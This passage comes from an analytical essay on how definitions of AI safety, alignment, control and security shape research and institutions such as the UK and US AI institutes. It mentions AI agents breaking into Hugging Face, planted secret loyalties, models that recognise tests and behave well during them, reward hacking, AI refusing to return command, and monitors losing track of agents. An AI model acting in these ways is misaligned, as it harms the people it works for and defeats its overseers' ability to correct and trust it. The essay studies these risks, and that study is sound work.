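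OpenAI's missed warnings are a less clear case. Staff had seen a message board in May and traced an alarm to one in June, but the leaders of the July response didn't understand its significance. This was a failure to share information rather than a case of one team relying on another, though the result was much the same. OpenAI concedes that agents' behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety and security incidents. It is now specifying which teams must respond to misalignment and who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, it expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. They can pause it before agreeing whether the cause is a hack, a misaligned agent or a broken test.

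## Problems that most schemes leave out

OpenAI's responders can pause a run when an alert suggests that agents are doing something they shouldn't. Some of the most serious problems with AI would never trigger such an alert, because every system might be doing what its operator wants. Definitions that start from a disobedient machine or a hostile outsider tend to leave these problems out. Many also leave out how to tell whether a system is obedient, and whether it has interests of its own.

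### Many operators and many AIs

Christiano's definition of intent alignment involves one AI and one operator. Critch and Krueger expect powerful AI to serve many people at once, so they write about delegation instead, in which people hand a task to one or more AI systems. They distinguish four types and always count the people first. For the courier firm with the pavement robots, the types might look like this:

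- Single/single: the firm gives all its deliveries to one AI agent.
- Single/multi: the firm has a separate agent for each district, and the agents have to cooperate.
- Multi/single: several firms and the city share one AI system that directs all the robots.
- Multi/multi: each firm has its own agents, and their robots use the same pavements.

A firm counts as a single operator if it is organised well enough for an AI to treat it like one person.

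Single/single delegation is more or less the alignment problem as most researchers discuss it. In the other cases, it is unclear what "aligned" means. It could mean that each system serves its own operator, or that the systems together serve everybody. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* quotes an interview in which Critch imagines many AI systems very quickly making some people rich and others poor. Asked whether such AI is aligned, he can only answer that it is "aligned for some of them".

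AI systems that each do what their owner wants can also leave everyone worse off. Suppose ten firms send robots onto the same pavements. A firm that speeds up its robots gains 3, but the extra jams and collisions reduce every firm's payoff by 1, including its own. Each firm therefore gains 3 − 1 = 2 by speeding up, whatever the others do. If all ten do it, each ends up with 3 − 10 = −7. Retraining one firm's agent wouldn't help that firm, because it would get −9 if it slowed down alone. Critch compares the problem to pollution, and thinks effects of this kind are more likely to end humanity than a failure to align individual systems.

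An unstoppable AI system may have no single developer to blame. Critch and Krueger imagine that one group runs a powerful AI system that would be unstoppable if it had a certain key ability. Another group publishes an algorithm that provides this ability, and the system finds and uses it. The system becomes unstoppable, though neither group built an unstoppable AI or tried to make one safe.

Critch's main worry is timing. A company can't sell a powerful AI that doesn't do what anybody wants, so it has a commercial reason to solve the single/single problem. Once the company succeeds, the AI spreads from the laboratory into the economy. Outsiders want a share of control, and the creators may quarrel over how to use the system. The creators can also make money by selling copies, which rivals imitate. By then there is little time to solve the multi/multi problem, and it is less clear that anyone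 will profit from solving it.

Many researchers would still begin with one AI and one person, which is a sensible place to start. Critch and Krueger call alignment the "first and simplest prerequisite" for bringing highly intelligent AI into society. People might then handle the rest through treaties and institutions. Countries signed the Montreal Protocol against ozone-destroying chemicals in 1987, only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage, and a community with no formal hierarchy maintains the internet's basic protocols. By contrast, Critch and Krueger cite the stock market "flash crash" of May 2010, which took minutes and which competing trading algorithms helped to cause. They don't predict which precedent AI will follow, but they recommend preparing for the worse one. The precedents suggest that people can coordinate if they have time.

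### Influence that people lose gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas, Krueger and colleagues, 2025) describes how many obedient AI systems could leave humanity powerless without any of them seizing control. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today both because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because they depend on people to do the work. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has always existed. If AI does the work instead, the dependence disappears and people's ability to steer weakens.

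Consumers account for about 70% of US spending, and for over a century about 60% of GDP has gone to workers. Most people have money to spend because somebody needs their work. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and workers earn 60. AI then makes the economy ten times larger, but the workers' share falls to 10%. They now earn 100, so they may be better off, but businesses can make far more money by serving whoever receives the other 900. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. If AI companies then bid up the price of land and energy until 100 units no longer cover food and rent, the disempowerment is absolute.

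Some researchers treat culture as a set of ideas and practices that compete to spread. Until now these have depended on human hosts, so a custom that destroyed its community tended to disappear with it. Ideas that AI systems can create and pass on don't depend on human hosts in the same way. One early example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing Chat in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts ended up in training data, and models from other companies can now adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

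States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Even a dictator needs people to staff the security forces, and those people can refuse orders. Governments that live on oil revenue already have less reason to listen to their citizens. A government that taxed AI companies and relied on AI police would have even less reason to listen.

These systems may not correct one another. If the state taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, for example, people would depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depended on them for taxes, so the problem would move from the economy to politics. Companies that profit from replacing people can also spend some of their growing wealth on influencing laws and public opinion.

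*Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks for signs of disempowerment in how people use AI, adds an intermediate stage. Before people compete with autonomous agents, they will probably compete with teams that combine people and AI assistants. If those teams are more efficient but their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from those values even while people still hold every job.

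All this can happen while each AI follows the goals somebody has set for it. Intent alignment therefore excludes the problem, and so does AI control, because no AI is deliberately trying to get around the safeguards. Some lists of risks do include it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* classes "gradual loss of control" as unintentional and caused by many agents. It concludes that much of the remedy lies in how society adopts AI and whether people's needs are met, rather than in the models.

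The best reason for leaving out gradual disempowerment is that nobody has defined it well enough to work on. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) finds that researchers still need a formal framework that clearly defines it, even for military systems alone. Kulveit and colleagues admit that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of disempowerment scenarios, points out that they assume technological progress continues without interruption while people lose power. That assumption is questionable, because people who lose their jobs might vote to interrupt that progress.

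Kulveit and colleagues would reply that anyone who resists the pressure to use AI will lose out to those who don't. This establishes that the pressure would exist, but not that it would overcome resistance. Still, researchers can start measuring before the theory is settled. Proposed measures include AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how much popular culture they produce.

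### A few people with obedient AI

People who want to seize power illegally have always needed a lot of help, and some of the helpers may talk. Suppose a coup requires 500 soldiers and officials, and each has a 1% chance of warning the authorities. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody gives a warning is

0.99^500 ≈ 0.7%

If AI systems can do the work of all but five of them, it is

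0.99^5 ≈ 95%

Plotters could get such help in several ways. A president could have AI soldiers built to obey only the president. An insider at an AI company could plant a secret loyalty, like the engineer's, in models that the army later buys. Or the company's leaders could keep its most capable model to themselves and use it to plan.

In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, Krueger counts sudden coups by people without legitimacy among the dangers that would remain if researchers solved alignment. Intent alignment can't rule out such a coup, because the AI is trying to do what its operator wants. Proponents of AI control define it as aimed at misaligned AI, but this AI is aligned with the plotters.

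Carlsmith also excludes the case, because he calls an AI rogue only if neither its user nor its designer intended its power-seeking. If a doomsday cult builds an AI to destroy the world, the AI hasn't gone rogue when it tries, even though it behaves just like one that has. A dictator's AI general can invade another country without going rogue if the dictator wanted the invasion, but it goes rogue if it refuses to hand back command of the army.

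There is a case for this boundary, since preventing coups is a job for constitutions, courts and armies, and machine-learning researchers have no special knowledge of who ought to rule. A technique for making AI obedient also works the same way whether or not the person giving orders was elected, unless somebody builds that condition in.

But AI developers can provide some safeguards themselves. They can train a military model to refuse plainly unlawful orders, record what their own executives ask of the most capable models, and let outsiders search for secret loyalties. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recommend using AI control against misuse as well, so its methods may help with a problem that its definition leaves out.

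Someone who cares only about rogue AI also has a reason to worry about people using AI to stage a coup. The plotters would have to trust AI systems with a great deal of power, and they couldn't easily have other people check those systems without revealing the plot. If the AI had plans of its own, the coup would give it much of the power it needed to carry them out.

### Power that people give away

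People can also deliberately hand power to AI systems because it is useful, as when a company appoints an AI chief executive or a city buys robot police. They might also come to believe that AI systems deserve rights, including a share in politics. None of this is a loss of control in Carlsmith's sense. He contrasts rogue AI power with everything else, including AI systems that are neither rogue nor under human control, such as law-abiding AI citizens.

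He grants that the result could be bad, but he excludes it because he thinks discussions of alignment have often conflated two questions. The first is how to stop AI systems from seeking power in unintended ways. The second is how to make sure things go well when AI systems have power but haven't sought it in those ways. He thinks people in the field have been too interested in preventing bad outcomes in the second case.

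The exclusion depends on the word "voluntary", which Carlsmith uses to rule out manipulation and coercion. Suppose a company's board appoints an AI chief executive because every competitor has one and the company is losing money. No AI has deceived or threatened the board, so the transfer counts as voluntary. Kulveit and colleagues would see the same decision as a step towards disempowerment, because the directors would have lost their business by refusing. Both descriptions are accurate. A government's choice is even harder to call voluntary, because it binds citizens who voted against it and people who aren't born yet.

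Manipulation is also hard to define. For example, a very capable AI could make an honest argument for its own promotion that almost nobody could resist, and it is unclear whether that would count. Carlsmith thinks that preventing the flagrant cases would help a lot, and that borderline manipulation is often less bad because it is borderline. He acknowledges that some unclear cases could have enormous stakes, and that people might have to settle those in advance or build AI systems that can work out what people would say on reflection.

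Critch and Krueger set aside a related case, in which AI leads humanity to extinction even though people could have prevented it at every point. They say this case may be very important, but they concentrate on AI that people can't stop.

Voluntary transfers still matter even if the definition leaves them out. Carlsmith points out that an AI that already does most of a laboratory's security work can sabotage that work more easily, and an AI that runs the police can use force. A society could therefore hand over nearly everything voluntarily and lose control only at the end, when the systems start to go rogue and nobody can stop them. He hopes people will keep trying to understand and shape their situation, with AI systems as capable assistants. That hope concerns the second question, which somebody has to work on even if alignment researchers don't.

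### Knowing whether a system is aligned

A board thinking of appointing an AI chief executive needs to know what the AI is trying to do. Krueger calls finding this out the assurance problem, and considers it separate from alignment and potentially much harder. Developers shape a model's goals only indirectly, through training, and then have to guess which goals it has learned.

Some invented numbers show how a developer can succeed at alignment and still fail at assurance. Suppose one in ten models trained in a certain way has dangerous motives. A test exposes half of the dangerous models and never accuses a harmless one. Out of 1,000 models, 50 dangerous ones pass along with all 900 harmless ones, so the chance that a model that passes is dangerous is

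50 / 950 ≈ 5%

If the dangerous models learn to recognise the test and behave well during it, all 100 of them pass. The chance that a model that passes is dangerous goes back up to 10%, and the developer has learned nothing by testing. The 900 harmless models are aligned, but nobody can tell which ones they are.

Christiano's definition of alignment leaves out whether anyone knows that an AI is aligned, because the words "is trying" describe only the AI. That seems right for a definition, since inventing a better way to examine a model wouldn't make the model aligned. Krueger also separates being aligned from being known to be aligned. But he thinks that when a company calls its model aligned, people shouldn't believe it without strong justification, which developers are unwilling and probably unable to provide.

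Critch and Krueger had already treated part of the problem separately. They hold that people need three abilities to delegate to AI successfully: comprehension, instruction and control. Comprehension means understanding how a system works and what it will do, ideally before instructing it. Control, in their sense, means being able to keep or regain command of the situation when comprehension and instruction fail, for instance by unplugging the machine.

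Researchers have some methods for gathering evidence that a model is safe, but each has a gap. For misuse, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes two kinds of safety case. In the first, developers argue that the model isn't capable of causing the harm, which becomes harder to argue as models improve. The second relies on a red team that attacks the safeguards with extra advantages, such as full knowledge of how they work, to make up for the greater effort a real attacker might put in. Red-team tests measure how hard it is for people to get at a dangerous ability, but Google DeepMind's researchers say that relating the result to overall risk needs more work. The tests also provide little evidence about the model's own goals.

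Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe sandwiching, a way to test oversight. Researchers choose a subject in which the model knows more than its supervisor but less than an expert. The supervisor tries to get good behaviour out of the model, and the expert judges whether the supervisor succeeded. For example, a law student might supervise a model's legal advice, and a judge might check the results. Researchers hope that techniques that pass will also work where no expert exists, but nobody could check that directly with a model more capable than every human.

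### The interests of AI systems

Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, defines a safe AI system as one that people can rely on not to act against human interests, and an aligned one as having goals that match human goals. Neither definition mentions the AI's own interests. He objects to applying them to an AI person, meaning an AI with moral standing similar to a human's, perhaps because it is capable of joy and suffering. A person with proper self-respect will sometimes put their own interests first. Designing an AI person to be safe and aligned means designing one who won't, and he thinks this is generally wrong even if the AI is happy.

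In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) focus more on the process of building an AI and making it safe. They imagine that in about 2080 a company builds Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain, from scans of thousands of volunteers. The engineers adjust her by trial and error. After the equivalent of several million years of brain activity, her mental life resembles a dream or a psychosis, and it takes roughly another million before she can think coherently. She is then intelligent enough that safety rules require the company to test her with attacks in a secure virtual environment. Making her safe involves confining her, watching her and changing her goals. These are standard methods for dealing with a dangerous machine, but using them on a person would be seriously wrong.

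Bradley and Saad chose an emulated brain, Emma, as their example partly because people have no incentive yet to discount its interests. They then apply the same challenges to the near-term successors of today's language models. They hold that a system merits moral consideration if there is a non-negligible probability that it has moral interests. They want developers to delay such systems until the ethical problems are resolved, because a company could copy and sell an aligned system very soon after making the first one, so an alignment process that wrongs Emma might also wrong a million others. They don't claim that ethical alignment is impossible or recommend building such systems unaligned.

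Carlsmith has the same worry about his own work. He can imagine cases where AI systems would be justified in going rogue, or where the future would be better if they did, for example because they have better values than the dictator they serve. He has postponed the subject because losing control seems more urgent and harder to correct, but he writes that "the delay sits uneasy".

Urgency is also the practical reason given for leaving AI interests out of safety. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) presents this argument, then argues against it. Many standard safety tests deceive the model about its situation, so a duty to treat models well could delay urgent work, even though nobody knows whether the models are conscious. Giving an AI the right not to be switched off would also remove one of the main ways people can control it.

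*Against AI Welfare* (2025) makes the more basic objection that care should go to living beings before AI. It proposes a "Precarity Guideline" for deciding who is entitled to care, instead of emphasising the potential for suffering. The guideline would settle the matter for anyone who accepts it, but people who think suffering is what counts have little reason to accept it.

*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* tries to avoid the question of consciousness. If AI systems have states that work like welfare, those states will affect what the systems do, whether or not the systems feel anything. If something that functions like frustration makes an agent more likely to attack its surroundings when it gets stuck, a safety team has a reason to reduce it. This makes AI welfare a safety concern only where it affects behaviour, which leaves out a system that suffers quietly and does its job.

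MINT's *AI Welfare*, a review of recent work, finds digital minds almost entirely absent from major governance frameworks, such as the statement from the Paris AI Action Summit. Some US states, however, have already moved to ban legal personhood for AI.

### Comparing the definitions

The table compares these six problems with the Hugging Face break-in and the secret loyalty the engineer planted. "Disputed" means that people who use a definition disagree about the problem, or that the answer depends on details of the case. "Security" means protecting AI systems from attack. The last column uses Google DeepMind's four areas, including those for which its strategy offers no remedy.

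| Problem | Outcome alignment | Intent alignment | AI control | Broad safety | Catastrophic safety | Security | Sorting by source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many operators and AIs | In | Out | Out | In | In | Out | In |
| Gradual disempowerment | In | Out | Out | Disputed | In | Out | In |
| Seizure of power | In | Out | Out | In | In | Disputed | Disputed |
| Voluntary transfer | In | Out | Out | Disputed | Disputed | Out | In |
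| Assurance | Disputed | Out | Out | In | In | Out | Out |
| AI interests | Disputed | Out | Out | Disputed | Out | Out | Out |
| Hugging Face break-in | In | In | In | In | Disputed | In | In |
| Secret loyalty | In | Disputed | In | In | Disputed | In | In |

Gradual disempowerment fits the catastrophic conception of safety more clearly than the broad one, which seems wrong because every catastrophic harm is a harm. The explanation is that many people count a permanent loss of humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe even if nobody's life gets worse. Kulveit and colleagues say this about relative disempowerment. The broad conception requires harm, and it is unclear whether Harding and Kirk-Giannini count losing power as a harm. They leave questions of legitimacy out of AI safety, but they include research on the private concentration of power, and they treat permanent political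 disempowerment as a larger version of a familiar social harm.

A seizure of power can fall outside all four of Google DeepMind's risk areas. Using a model to stage a coup is misuse if a customer does it, but if the developer's own chief executive does it, it is neither misuse nor misalignment, for the same reason as when the chief executive ordered the secret loyalty. It isn't a mistake, because the AI knows what it is doing, and it isn't structural, because changing one person's behaviour would have prevented it. Security has the same gap, because it guards against thieves breaking in to get the model, and the chief executive already has access.

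AI control leaves out assurance because control is supposed to work even if the AI is misaligned. The developer still needs evidence, but about the safeguards rather than the AI's motives.

The most unexpected entry may be the one for AI interests under broad safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's precise definition covers research aimed at reducing harms from "AI systems' development and deployment", and it doesn't restrict who can be harmed. If Emma suffers while the engineers adjust her, her development has harmed her, and research on how to prevent that would count as AI safety. The entry is unexpected because they usually write about harms that AI systems cause, which suggests that the victim is someone other than the AI.

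## What the categories have done to research agendas and institutions

A definition of safety that leaves out the interests of AI systems, or the gradual loss of human influence, does harm only if it leads people to do less work on those problems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect this kind of effect, since the boundaries of a field influence what researchers read and whom governments consult. The effect is hard to test because categories and work usually change together. If a government drops "safety" from an agency's name and also drops its research on bias, the new name may have caused the cut, or a minister may have wanted the cut and picked a name to match. The most useful cases for testing the effect are those where the name changed but the work continued, or where the work changed before the name did.

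### Who writes papers with whom

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (December 2025), Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller measured how separately AI safety and AI ethics researchers work. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They compiled 114 terms typical of safety and 102 typical of ethics, kept the papers that matched at least one, and used a language model to remove irrelevant ones. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 people.

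Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by dividing the number of safety terms it matched by the number of all terms it matched. A paper with three safety terms and one ethics term would score 0.75. About 45% of the papers were purely about safety, 46% purely about ethics, and fewer than 10% mixed. They scored people the same way, across all their papers, and limited the analysis of collaboration to the 4,564 people with at least two papers.

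They found that 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same group. Of the collaborations that involved a safety researcher, 73.5% were with another safety researcher, and the figure for ethics was 68.2%. The overall figure is higher than both because a collaboration between the groups counts once in the total but lowers both groups' percentages. The three numbers imply about 277 collaborations within safety and 214 within ethics for every 100 between them:

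safety: 277 / (277 + 100) ≈ 73.5%

ethics: 214 / (214 + 100) ≈ 68.2%

overall: (277 + 214) / (277 + 214 + 100) ≈ 83.1%

If people had chosen their partners at random, about half of the collaborations would have been within a group. Safety and ethics researchers were also further apart in the wider network. Chains of up to five co-authorships connected 16.9% of the possible safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels.

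The 83% probably overstates the separation, because the papers that make two people collaborators also determine their labels. If Ann and Ben write two papers together and nothing else, they get identical scores and count as a collaboration within a group, whatever the papers are about. Comparing the result with shuffled labels doesn't correct for this, because shuffling breaks the link between people's labels and their own papers.

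Someone whose papers are all purely about safety can't have co-written one with someone whose papers are all purely about ethics. Every collaboration between the groups must therefore involve somebody with a mixed record, as 51% of the people in the analysis had. The percentages fit together only if the calculation put these people on one side or the other. So Roytburg and Miller can't be right that four in five collaborations were between people "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics".

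A different measure in the same study avoids the circularity because it labels each paper only by its own vocabulary. It links papers that share an author, and 71.2% of these links joined papers from the same side, where chance would again give about half. The divide is still clear, but people cross it fairly often.

Roytburg and Miller also conclude that communication between the fields depends on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest chains between safety and ethics researchers. With the field labels shuffled, the figure was still 53%. Most of the concentration would therefore exist without any divide between the fields, because a few people collaborate with many others.

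The study covers only conference papers, not journals, company reports or preprints, and it measures who writes together rather than who reads whom. It also can't explain the divide. The labels might keep people apart, but so might their training, since attacking neural networks and studying how courts use risk scores require different skills. Roytburg and Miller think the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual, and they blame separate conferences, departments and funding sources. That is plausible, but they didn't measure the effect of any of these. They also believe that the divide has spread to policy, and complain that international safety reports largely neglect bias. But the report they cite, the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, covered bias.

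### A list of five problems

Categories may have more influence when they come as a list of things to do. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues published in 2016, set out five problems. The courier firm's robots could have all of them:

- **Negative side effects.** A robot delivers the parcel but drives through a flower bed, because its training never penalised that.
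- **Reward hacking.** It learns to record parcels as delivered without delivering them.
- **Scalable oversight.** The firm can check only a few of the thousands of deliveries, and wants the robots to behave well on the rest.
- **Safe exploration.** A robot has to try new routes to find better ones, but it shouldn't try the motorway.
- **Distributional shift.** It learned to drive in summer and now there is ice.

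Roytburg and Miller trace later work on alignment, control and interpretability back to this list. They offer this as history and don't test it. Some of that work might have started anyway, since Bostrom had already written about capability control in 2014.

The 2016 list did have one easily traced effect, on how the field was measured. Roytburg and Miller looked for terms typical of safety research in surveys that deal with the list's five problems, so a paper was more likely to count as safety research in 2025 if it used vocabulary descended from the list. This doesn't show that the list shaped the field itself.

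The UK government's recent *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* announced that researchers anywhere in the world could apply to the AI Security Institute for up to £200,000. The money was for work to harden critical industries, prevent misuse and ensure that people can oversee and control highly capable systems. Of these aims, only oversight has an obvious precursor on the 2016 list, because all five problems on that list are accidents and none involves an attacker.

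Advances in technology explain the change better than the word "security" does, although this was the institute's first grant fund under its new name. In 2016, criminals could not ask a chatbot for malicious code. The institute had also planned to study misuse from the beginning, when it still had "safety" in its name. The 2026 Singapore agenda kept the word "safety" and also goes well beyond the 2016 list, with a heading for making society more resilient.

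Old problems can also persist after their original headings are dropped. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had already engaged in reward hacking in the 2016 sense, but OpenAI first reported the incident under "Security".

### Capability gains presented as safety

When a label brings money and goodwill, people have a reason to apply it to work they were doing anyway. Critics say AI companies do this when they present ordinary model improvements as progress on safety, a practice usually called "safetywashing".

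The main evidence comes from a 2024 paper by Richard Ren and colleagues, *Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?* It compared dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capabilities and the computing power used to train them. Many of the safety scores rose closely with both, so a developer could improve those scores just by building a bigger model.

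Suppose models that score 50% on a test of general knowledge usually score 40% on a test of truthfulness, and models that score 70% on general knowledge usually score 60% on truthfulness. A company replaces a model that scores 50% and 40% with one that scores 70% and 61%, and advertises a gain of 21 points in truthfulness. Twenty of those points would normally come with the gain in general knowledge, so at most one is due to the company's work on truthfulness.

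That company's customers do get a more truthful model, and they may not care why. The complaint is about credit. If a foundation pays for safety research and gets improvements the company would have made anyway for commercial reasons, its money has bought very little.

A strong correlation also doesn't prove that anyone has relabelled capabilities research as safety research. Training GPT-3 to follow instructions was alignment research by the standards of the people who did it, and it made the model far more useful, so a test would have shown alignment and capabilities improving together. Ren and colleagues propose defining safety research as work towards goals that are measurably distinct from general capabilities, which would exclude some useful alignment work.

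The findings show that companies could use many benchmarks to pass off capability as safety, but not how often they do. They also don't show that the definitions are to blame, though a broad definition, such as the Arbital definition of alignment that Christiano criticised, makes such misrepresentation easier.

Roytburg and Miller use "safetywashing" differently, to mean treating benchmark scores and red-team results as substitutes for ethical standards. Even if a model legitimately passed every such test, it would still be unclear whose values the tests reflect.

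### From safety to security in Britain

Public bodies offer a clearer test because they publish their remits and their name changes can be dated. Britain announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), listed four areas for early evaluations: capabilities that would help malicious people, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. The effects on society included biased output and systemic discrimination. The paper addressed the terms themselves briefly, stating that "both AI safety and security are in scope."

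The institute did study bias. In one early experiment, researchers invented profiles of teenagers and had a language model act as a friend giving career advice (AI Safety Institute, 2024). When they told the model that a teenager interested in French and history had affluent parents, it recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4% of the time. When they said the same teenager's parents were less affluent, it recommended diplomat 13% of the time and historian 74%. The researchers chose career advice because it could plausibly affect what a person earns.

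On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the UK technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. A new team there would work with the Home Office on criminal misuse, such as AI-made images of child sexual abuse. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

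Kyle explained the decision twice on 24 February, in slightly different terms. In a written statement, reproduced in UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he told MPs that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". He added that the team's work "doesn't centre on" freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute "will not focus" on such issues, which sounds more like an instruction than the statement's description of existing practice. In both documents, he said that other parts of his department were dealing with bias, for example through a competition, the Fairness Innovation Challenge.

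| Subject | Remit in November 2023 | Remit in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks | Included | Included |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Not named, though cybercrime was | Named, with a new team for criminal misuse |
| Bias and discrimination | Included | Left to other parts of the department |
| Privacy and psychological effects | Included | Not mentioned |
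| Loss of control | Included | Included, as risks "from the models themselves" |

Kyle's claim of continuity has some support. Before the institute existed, the UK government had decided to keep bias and misinformation off the main agenda of its 2023 summit. Its *AI Safety Summit introduction* explained that existing international and domestic processes were the best place for them. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the institute under both names, said in 2025 that it had focused on security "from the start". By February 2024, the researchers who ran the career-advice experiment were turning to psychological effects and to how AI influences what people believe.

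But "always" is an exaggeration, because the 2023 remit named discrimination and the institute published experiments on it. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* gave a way to check training data for bias as its example of a technical tool the institute might provide. The 2025 press release was also inconsistent, quoting Kyle as saying that the institute's work "won't change" and then calling the announcement a "reset".

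Researchers were already moving away from studying bias about a year before the institute got its new name, so the name can't have started the shift. It may have made the shift harder to reverse, because a future director who wanted to study career advice would now have to explain how that related to security.

Khlaaf, a well-known critic of AI developers' safety methods, was concerned instead about the institute's partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory. In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, Khlaaf welcomed signs that the institute might investigate the risks of using advanced AI in defence, but warned that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" in the name of security could clear such systems before they were ready. Khlaaf also called for evaluations insulated from industry partnerships. On the day it renamed the institute, the government had also announced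 an agreement with Anthropic, which makes some of the models the institute tests.

The institute can't test the most advanced models without the companies' help, as Kyle would presumably answer, but the objection stands because an examiner who depends on a company's goodwill has a reason to be gentle. The change of name doesn't affect this. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, think the institute has been highly effective and credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, but they point out that it still has no legal power to make companies share their models. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, likewise describes it as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow louder.

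### Alignment research at a security institute

Despite its name, the AI Security Institute has made it a priority to study whether models do what people intend. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, is about the chance that a monitor will catch an AI agent doing something undesirable. The monitor is often another AI model, which reads the agent's actions and written reasoning. The institute wrote that "Alignment is not solved" and mentioned an incident during its own testing in which a system had not behaved as intended.

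In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical paper behind the post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that make models easy to monitor in tests the institute runs before models are released. Many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. The AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* introduces an earlier study, from May 2026, which drew on 25 interviews with experts to map how oversight might fail. The study covers auditing models before release, watching them in use and investigating incidents afterwards, all of which other writers classify as assurance or AI control.

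The AI Security Institute also still uses the older word, "safety". Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the institute as a government organisation dedicated to "AI safety and security research".

This is good evidence against the simple view that names drive work, but weaker evidence that the name had no effect at all. A handful of publications doesn't show how the institute divides its budget, and nobody can observe what it would have done under the old name. Events may also have kept alignment on the agenda in spite of the name. After the break-in at Hugging Face, a security body could hardly ignore agents that attack other companies without being told to. On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the prime minister, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Given his position,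 the institute would probably study oversight under any name.

No comparable event protected research on bias, and a minister had given an explicit instruction against it. In Britain, ministers' instructions to the institute seem to explain the pattern better than the words "safety" and "security" do.

### Standards and innovation in the United States

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that national security had served as an excuse for censorship and regulation, and promised that these would no longer limit innovators. CAISI would be the industry's main point of contact in the government. Its tasks were to:

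- make voluntary agreements with AI developers and test for "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons
- compare American AI systems with those of adversaries, and look for backdoors and other hidden behaviour in the adversaries' systems
- develop voluntary standards and good practice for AI security
- oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments"

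The list doesn't mention bias, alignment or loss of control.

Commentators disagreed about how much had changed. *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics* (Carvao, 2025) described the new name as a sign of a deeper shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competitiveness. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (MacKenzie) reported the opposite view, that the institute's core mission was continuing under a new name with support from both parties.

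Both sides have some evidence. Opposing foreign regulation is trade policy, and it is hard to see how it makes any AI system safer. But the government's taskforce for testing the national security risks of AI was set up in November 2024, before the institute was renamed. According to a note later added to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the taskforce kept growing under CAISI and had members from more than ten agencies by May 2026. NIST, which houses CAISI, even returned to misalignment under the heading of security, in its 2026 request for information on AI agents.

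The same secretary gave the American institute its new name and new tasks on the same day, a few months after a change of president, so the timing can't show that the name changed the tasks. A comparison with the British institute is more informative. Both institutes lost the word "safety" from their names within four months of each other, and both were told to concentrate on weapons and cyberattacks. But only the American one was told to fight foreign regulation, and the British one kept publishing about alignment, so losing the word did not lead both institutes to the same work.

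NIST had also set up a group of more than 280 organisations, the AI Safety Institute Consortium, to help develop guidelines and ways of measuring AI. On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium and gave it a wider scope, including innovation, adoption and promoting American AI. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, much of the previous work will continue.

The consortium's six task groups show that a title can reveal little about the work done under it. One group restarts earlier work on chemical and biological security, which fits "safety" at least as well as "innovation". Another, Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations, aims to help intelligence analysts use language models with confidence. Its listed problems are misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, flawed reasoning and vulnerability to attack. Someone searching government websites for work on bias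 would find this group, but its work may reveal little about whether a model gives poorer teenagers worse career advice.

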